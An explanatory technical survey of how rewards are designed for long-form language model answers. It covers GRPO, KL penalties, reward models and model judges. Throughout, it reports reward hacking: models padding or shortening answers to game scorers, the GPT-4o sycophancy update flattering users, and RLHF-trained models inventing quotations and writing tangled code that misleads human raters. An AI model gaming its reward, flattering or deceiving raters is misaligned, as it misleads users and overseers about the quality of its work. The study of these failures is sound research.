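# Reward design for long-form answers in language model reinforcement learning

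## How a long answer becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a procedure grades the result with a number, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make better-graded actions more frequent. For a language model, the action is writing text. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and writes several answers to it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word and samples from those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and its grade is its reward. After each batch, training makes high-reward answers a little more likely and low-reward answers a little less likely.

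This loop never shows the model a correct answer, so the model learns what makes an answer good only through the reward, a single number. That matters little for arithmetic, where each problem has one right result. But an explanation of a disease or a comparison of pension schemes can be good in many forms and bad in many more. Reward design is deciding how to turn such an answer into a single number.

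Training produces too many answers for people to score each one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model trained to reason, describes training steps that each used 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million scored answers. Human opinion can shape how answers are scored, but a program or another model has to do the scoring.

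### From scores to updates

A score of 0.7 means little by itself. On a hard question it may be the best the model has ever done, and on an easy one a lapse. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each answer with the other rollouts for the same question. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

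In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. An answer whose reward is above the group's average has a positive advantage, so training raises the probability of its tokens (the words and word fragments the model writes one by one). Training lowers the probability of the tokens in answers below the average. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, took its baseline from a second network that learned to predict rewards and was usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computing resources a second network needs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

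When one reward covers the whole answer, every token gets the same advantage, which doesn't separate good passages from bad ones. If a 600-word explanation with two false sentences gets the highest reward in its group, training reinforces those sentences along with the rest. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

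Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and some researchers think it a mistake. It doesn't change the order of the answers to one question, but it changes how much that question counts relative to others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a question whose rewards are nearly all alike gets extra weight, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and also the division by answer length, which in the original method reinforces short successful answers more per token and penalizes long failures less. However, if the standard deviation is left out, the size of each update depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library.

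### The KL penalty

Most set-ups that use a learned scorer add a charge for moving away from the model as it was before this training began. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

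*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's reward, with $\beta$ at 0.01. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start of training therefore loses 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. This is a small penalty, since the rewards are first rescaled to a standard deviation of one. GRPO keeps the penalty outside the reward, as a separate term in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

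A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, is accurate only on text resembling its training data. The penalty weighted by $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and therefore near that text. Liu and colleagues reason that a fixed rule doesn't have this limit, so they set $\beta$ to zero for rule-checked mathematics, which also saves memory. This is seldom possible for long answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to make fewer false statements and kept coefficients of 0.001 and 0.003, relying on the penalty to preserve good answers that the model could already give.

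### Why mathematics and code have a ready check

A contest problem in mathematics usually has one final answer. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model put that answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. With rewards only for accuracy and formatting, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

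The check depends on the answer being short. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify, and across many subjects the share was 45.4%. The reference answers for their school mathematics problems averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, the two standard test sets. A correct fifty-word answer may share little wording with the reference, and a string-matching rule will then mark it wrong.

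A long explanation is even harder to score because it has no final line that determines whether the whole answer is correct. It may be right in the second paragraph and wrong in the fifth, or accurate throughout but irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) contrast long responses with mathematics and code, where symbolic computation or running the program can verify an answer. They conclude that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying the factual accuracy of long responses. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked, "how do you give an objective reward for summarizing an article?" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Researchers have since proposed many methods, all of which reward something measurable as a substitute for the quality they want.

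### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people care about. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots, so training on human ratings assumes that what raters like in a controlled setting matches what later users want. Verifiable rewards are proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule checking only the boxed result gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

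Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it stands for, or even while lowering it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) first formalized the idea, using a cleaning robot as an example. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would much rather have the two clean rooms. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. Most rewards for long answers leave out much more of what matters than the second reward does.

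*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, reserving the term for a policy that ends up worse, by the true measure, than the policy it started from. Under that definition, a model that improves slightly in its first week of training and then spends a month learning to exploit the scorer has not hacked the reward if it still ends no worse than it started. The broader definition is more useful for long answers, where the usual problem is a score that rises without a matching gain in quality, and where there is seldom a reliable way to measure whether the model has become worse than it was at the start.

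While training R1 against a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek's researchers saw the reward rise as the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. They then limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. Rewards computed by programs, such as unit tests and exact-match checks, can also rise while performance falls. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book almost entirely about such rewards, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Training harder against an imperfect reward gives the model more chances to find ways to raise the reward without getting better at the task.

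### What the scorer compares, and who does the comparing

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three ways of scoring responses. DeepSeek used rules for questions that rules could settle. For questions with a known answer that could be worded freely, a model checked whether the response matched that answer. For creative writing, a model scored the response using only the question as context.

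In the second and third cases, a model does the scoring, but its task differs. A judge is a language model that rates how good an answer is. A verifier is a program or model that decides a narrow question, such as whether a given document supports a given sentence. The reward contains an external check when the scorer compares the answer, or its effects, with something that exists independently of the scorer's own rating. DeepSeek's scoring of creative writing did not include an external check.

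External checks are easy to oversell because most still rely on a model to compare the answer with the evidence, and the evidence doesn't help if the model misreads it. Chen, Asai and colleagues retrieve web pages, which exist independently of any scorer, but use a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether the answer contradicts them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B both to extract individual statements from an answer and to check them against search results.

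The choice of comparer can matter a good deal. Su and colleagues trained policies on mathematics with the same kind of expert reference answers, and changed only the size of the model that compared the answer with the reference. The policy reached 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter comparer and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one. However, two strong models from different companies agreed very closely about whether an answer matched its reference (their chance-corrected agreement was above 0.86, where 1 is perfect). This is encouraging, but two models can make the same mistake, and these were exam questions with short, objective answers.

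The main ways of scoring long answers differ in what they compare and who makes the comparison.

| Kind of comparison | What the answer is set against | Who usually compares | What is independent of the scorer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Another answer, or a general idea of quality | People, a reward model that imitates them, or a judge | Nothing |
| Criteria | A rubric, meaning a list of weighted criteria for this one question | A judge, criterion by criterion | At most the list itself; each mark is still an opinion |
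| Documents | Web pages, papers or the answer's own sources | A verifier, usually a language model | The documents |
| A reference text | An existing answer by a person or a stronger model | A word-matching rule or a model | The reference answer |
| A reader's later success | Known answers to further questions, or the outcome of a decision | A reader attempts the task, then a rule or model marks the result | The known answers or the outcome |
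| Other answers | More answers to the same question, from the same model or others | A model or formula that measures agreement or predictability | The other answers, which may share the same errors |

### Four answers to one question

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A patient asks how to prepare for an operation. A complete reply has eight key points, such as when to stop eating and which medicines to pause, and the patient needs all eight. The policy samples four answers:

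- SHORT makes 2 claims, both true, and covers 2 of the key points.
- FULL makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true, and covers 7.
- PADDED makes 40 claims, of which 38 are true, and covers 3. Most of it is accurate material about hospitals that the patient did not ask for.
- INVENTIVE makes 20 claims, of which 10 are true, and covers all 8. Every point is in there, mixed with as much falsehood as truth.

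A claim is a single checkable statement. FULL is the best of the four answers. Its two errors and one omission are still too many for a patient preparing for surgery, but SHORT leaves out six necessary things, PADDED leaves out five, and half of INVENTIVE's advice is false.

Suppose the reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The group's mean reward is (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.8375, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus this mean.

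| Answer | Factual precision | Coverage of key points | Advantage (reward minus mean) | Advantage divided by std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 1.00 | 2 of 8 | +0.1625 | +0.82 |
| FULL | 0.90 | 7 of 8 | +0.0625 | +0.32 |
| PADDED | 0.95 | 3 of 8 | +0.1125 | +0.57 |
| INVENTIVE | 0.50 | 8 of 8 | −0.3375 | −1.70 |

SHORT gets the largest push upwards, more than two and a half times that of FULL, and PADDED comes second. The problem comes entirely from checking each claim against the evidence without also checking the answer against the question, since the scorers made no errors and the documents are correct.

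When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model with factuality as the only reward, it learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. They explain that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to produce.

The original GRPO makes this worse by dividing by answer length. If every claim takes about the same number of words, each token of SHORT gets roughly 26 times the push of each token of FULL, because SHORT has the larger advantage and is a tenth as long.

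FULL has a positive advantage in the table only because INVENTIVE lowers the average. Training makes answers like INVENTIVE rarer, and soon a group may contain only the other three. Their mean is 0.95, which gives SHORT an advantage of +0.05, PADDED zero, and FULL −0.05. Training then begins to make FULL, the best answer, less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages of SHORT and FULL into +1.22 and −1.22, a stronger push than either answer got when INVENTIVE was in the group.

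## Ratings from people and the reward models trained on them

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write a good answer or give one a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to a score

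In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, raters picked the best of four candidates. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, raters ranked several answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking six answers yields 15.

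A reward model reads a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

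Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. The correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong when the rater chooses B (0.73 against 0.27).

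The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes nothing. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway. A more serious problem is that the gap measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 90% of raters prefer an answer with headings to the same answer without them. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Now suppose two other answers are identical except that one gives the wrong dose of a drug, and only 60% of raters prefer the correct one because few notice the error. That gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. A policy trained on these scores gets about five times as much reward for adding headings as for getting the dose right.

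People's choices are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

The same loss is still used for long texts. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to people's comparisons of pieces of writing. They combined its score with rewards for length and format to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words. The trained model scored 8.69 out of 10 on a writing benchmark, against 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1, and human annotators also preferred it in direct comparisons. But it had learned to exploit the rewards. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning" because these reliably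 scored well. It also repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length, and used sophisticated terms that the text didn't need. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward model isn't designed to capture detailed factual accuracy.

Some developers train reward models with the same loss but without human raters. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, removed requirements from a writing request, generated an answer to the weakened request, and labelled it worse than the answer to the full request. Training with a reward model built from such pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100 on the same benchmark. These labels are much less noisy than human ratings, but a reward model can learn from them only whether a text does what the request asked for.

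### What a rater can't see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score directly. It improves correctness only as far as people can recognise correct answers and the reward model has learned to imitate their judgments.

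A rating measures approval at the moment of reading. Suppose the rater is the patient preparing for an operation. The patient may well prefer INVENTIVE to FULL, because it covers one more key point and the patient can't tell which of its claims are false. The patient also can't see what SHORT leaves out without already knowing the key points. The patient finds out on the morning of the operation, long after giving the rating. Hiring more patients doesn't help, because they all lack the same information, and a larger reward model only predicts their mistaken preference more accurately.

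### Length

Raters who can't check an answer may rely on features they can see, and length is the best-studied of these. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the improvement came from longer output. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where gains can't come from length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

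| Preference data | Average length in tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people's ratings of answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack: votes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: machine-generated preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

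On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers, and on all three datasets, training with a reward for length alone did about as well as training with a reward model. Language models judged the comparisons in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT model before reinforcement learning gave longer texts than length-only training did, yet won just 48% of comparisons. Length-only training without the KL penalty won 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevented padding by repetition, so the policy had to add content to make its answers longer.

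Raters in the WebGPT data had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most training pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. It matched the raters on only 61.5% of test pairs. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. But balancing worked well on the technical answers, where the policy's outputs were shorter than those from ordinary training (148 tokens instead of 257) and won 57% of comparisons against them. Balancing seems to help when the preferences contain something besides length for a reward model to learn.

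Newer reward models often have the opposite bias and penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model with no length bias should score each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. An older model scored the padded version above the wrong answer more often than it did the shorter version. Several leading models did so less often, so padding a correct answer could make it lose to a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

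Fein and colleagues found a related bias against answers that express uncertainty. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was blunt than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Putting such an admission before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Correcting one bias can worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one of those newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token. As the penalty increased, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, training left both unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. A hedge adds tokens and scores badly, so cutting it raises the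 reward. This explains the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy, which may partly reflect having less room to work out an answer. A developer who measured only length would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases of this kind and found none that reported enough to rule out such a substitution.

### Agreement, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

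Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. Telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy, and the best-known case involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI started a full rollback the next day.

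The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike the raters in the comparisons described above, a user who presses one of these buttons grades a single answer, with no alternative beside it, in a conversation about their own affairs. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

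The tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same sort of feedback that had gone into the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019, because using the same raters for training and testing shows that the model has learned to please them, but not whether their ratings capture what matters.

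It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. OpenAI published its diagnosis a week after the release and called it an early assessment. It also named changes to memory and fresher training data as possible contributors, and did not report training a version of the update without the thumbs signal. More broadly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, and notes that it's often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or the combination is responsible.

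### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise, a worse problem than flattery, which a careful reader can at least see. In their main task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it against two different reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and one from people's judgments of such arguments. In a second task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

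| Training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong choices, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' tests. Wen and colleagues stress that this behavior emerged unintentionally from an ordinary training pipeline.

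In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute that the pipeline was ordinary. They reran the question task with the original code and general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, though the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, there was little left to reward except a persuasive argument.

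The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. They also tried the newer set-up with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so they report that the reward hacking had disappeared. That is true only if hacking requires the policy to get worse, as it does under strict definitions like the one in *Correlated Proxies*. Under the broader definition, a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat still counts as hacking.

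The critique seriously weakens the claim that a standard pipeline produces misleading models. A competent developer wouldn't hide the story from both models, and in the one setting the critics repaired, the policy learned to give correct answers because they earned more reward. The critique leaves the human results largely unchallenged. The critics didn't repeat the study with people, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. They also don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and people in the original study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The safest conclusion is that a policy trained against a scorer with no access to the evidence can become more convincing without becoming more correct. In the reading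 test the evidence was missing because of a bug, but people who rate long answers often lack it too, as when a patient rates advice about an operation.

### Rating after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an immediate rating as a forecast. The rater guesses how well things will turn out, and the answer being rated influences that guess, so a policy can earn reward by making people too optimistic. The paper proposes hindsight feedback, in which raters see the outcome before they rate the answer.

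The researchers simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. The chatbot advised a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. The researchers scored each decision separately from the shopper's feedback. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the policy was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. One trained model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated shopper learned before rating whether the product met the requirement, both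 satisfaction and the purchase score rose.

The simulation can be imperfect because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the policy gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to play shoppers talking to the two kinds of trained model. Satisfaction straight after the conversation, when an ordinary survey would measure it, was almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first model but was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first model and 23% for the second.

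This evidence comes from study participants rather than real users. They followed assigned requirements, chose among fixed questions and read replies written in advance, and the feedback that trained both models came entirely from a language model. Liang and colleagues didn't test the method on customers spending their own money or on a deployed assistant. Shopping is also a favourable case, because a purchase can be checked against a table of product features to see whether it was a mistake. The effects of a long explanation may take months to appear, and by then the reader will have consulted other sources and made other decisions, so it is hard to tell how much the answer contributed.

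## Language models as judges

A language model can judge answers from instructions alone, whereas a reward model must first be trained on thousands of comparisons. The developer gives the judge the question, the answer and a description of what makes an answer good, and the judge returns a verdict. Researchers call training against such verdicts reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

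In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the only practical way to reward open-ended research or good writing is with a judge or a reward model. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. But the reward contains no external check unless the judge also receives a reference answer or source documents.

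### Absolute scores and pairwise wins

A judge that gives an absolute score, also called a pointwise score, reads one answer and marks it on a fixed scale. Whole-number marks produce many ties, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use a finer score. They take the probability $p(x)$ that the judge assigns to each mark $x$ from 0 to 9 and compute the average mark:

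$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

If the judge assigns 70% probability to a score of 7 and 30% to a score of 8, the answer gets 7.3. An answer with a 60–40 split gets 7.4, although the most likely score for both answers is 7.

Absolute scores still bunch together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the scores within each group of rollouts spanned about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO spreads the scores out again when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it magnifies the judge's random errors by the same factor.

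A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Beam's developers compared every rollout with the same fixed answer, called the anchor. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the developers used the same order for all rollouts on a given question. Any bias towards the first position then affects those rollouts about equally and largely disappears when GRPO subtracts their average reward.

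A fixed reference answer has to be hard to beat. *Writing-RL* (2025) found that comparing responses with a reference separated good writing from bad better than absolute grades did, but that weak references soon stopped being useful. Once the policy wins nearly every comparison, the rollouts in a group all get the same reward and training stalls.

Developers can avoid this by comparing the rollouts with one another and rewarding each for its share of wins:

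$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,\right]$$

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of long-form generation, uses this reward as one of its baselines. The opponents improve along with the policy, but comparing every pair of eight rollouts takes 28 judgments, while absolute scoring takes eight. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long. If every comparison has a winner, the group's average reward is always one half, however good the answers are, so the reward curve can't be used to track progress. They measured progress separately, by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

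Some developers have the judge mark separate criteria instead, or use a pairwise win as one term in a larger reward.

### Agreement with experts

To validate a judge, researchers usually give it answers that experts have already compared and count how often its verdicts match theirs. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of long answers. The questions came from exam papers and a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. The experts compared both answers with a reference covering the key points and could call a tie. The judges saw the same references.

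GPT-5 matched the experts' labels 62.5% of the time, o1-mini 60.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.6% and GPT-4o 57.5%. A separate group of annotators with doctorates reached 79.9%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 47.7%.

Ties explain part of the gap. When the experts called two English answers equal, GPT-4o agreed in only 9.2% of cases. In training, a judge that always picks a winner rewards differences that don't exist. But excluding ties raised GPT-4o's score only to 63.9%, when random guessing would get 50%. Fan and colleagues also classified two judges' errors, and most were failures to identify an answer's key points or to penalize irrelevant and incorrect material. A judge with those faults would struggle to tell FULL from PADDED or INVENTIVE.

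Language model judges score higher on older tests. GPT-4o scored 89.2% on Feedback-Bench, for example, so a high published score may only mean that the test was easy.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Given two reports of similar length, GPT-4.1 picked the better one 91.9% of the time, Kimi K2 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.9%. These figures aren't comparable with those from *LFQA-E* because the labels came from other language models, which scored the reports against rubrics. Reviewers who had PhDs or were studying for them then removed the cases where they completely disagreed with the label. A high score therefore shows that a judge agrees with better-informed language models on the cases the reviewers kept.

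Ranking four reports correctly was much harder. The best judge did so 60.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 33.3%. The test gives a good reason to prefer comparisons to absolute scores. Judges were 24.8 points more accurate on average when they compared two reports than when they scored each one alone, because so many of their scores were 80 or 85. However, changing the order in which the reports were shown changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

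Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched individual experts on 68% of verdicts about ten pairs of research reports, while the experts matched one another on 58%. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, which had a correlation of 0.57 with one another. In these small samples, a strong judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did.

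How closely a judge agrees with experts also depends on which experts are chosen. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that a judge of long research answers agreed more closely overall with people who knew a neighbouring field than with specialists in the topic. On relevance, however, it agreed more with the specialists (54.7%) than with the first group (43.3%). The overall pattern is worrying in a reward because specialists are the most likely to notice subtle errors.

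### Why good agreement is not enough

These tests measure a judge on ordinary answers, but training changes which answers the judge grades. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to a kind of bad answer that makes up 0.1% of the test set. This lowers its measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. During training, the policy occasionally writes such an answer and gets a large reward, which makes the next one more likely. Eventually most of the policy's answers may be of this kind, and the same judge would then be wrong most of the time.

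Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. When a 3-billion-parameter judge rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 69% to 90% in 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Rewarding the policy for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more.

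A stronger judge, with 7 billion parameters, helped only partly. It accepted 22% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 54% late in training. The wrong answers it accepted looked normal. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

A judge's weaknesses affect training only if the policy produces answers that exploit them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the policy produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it. At 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. One that appears once in 50 answers and passes 30% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step, so the policy should learn it first. In all 12 main runs where any flaw took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest product.

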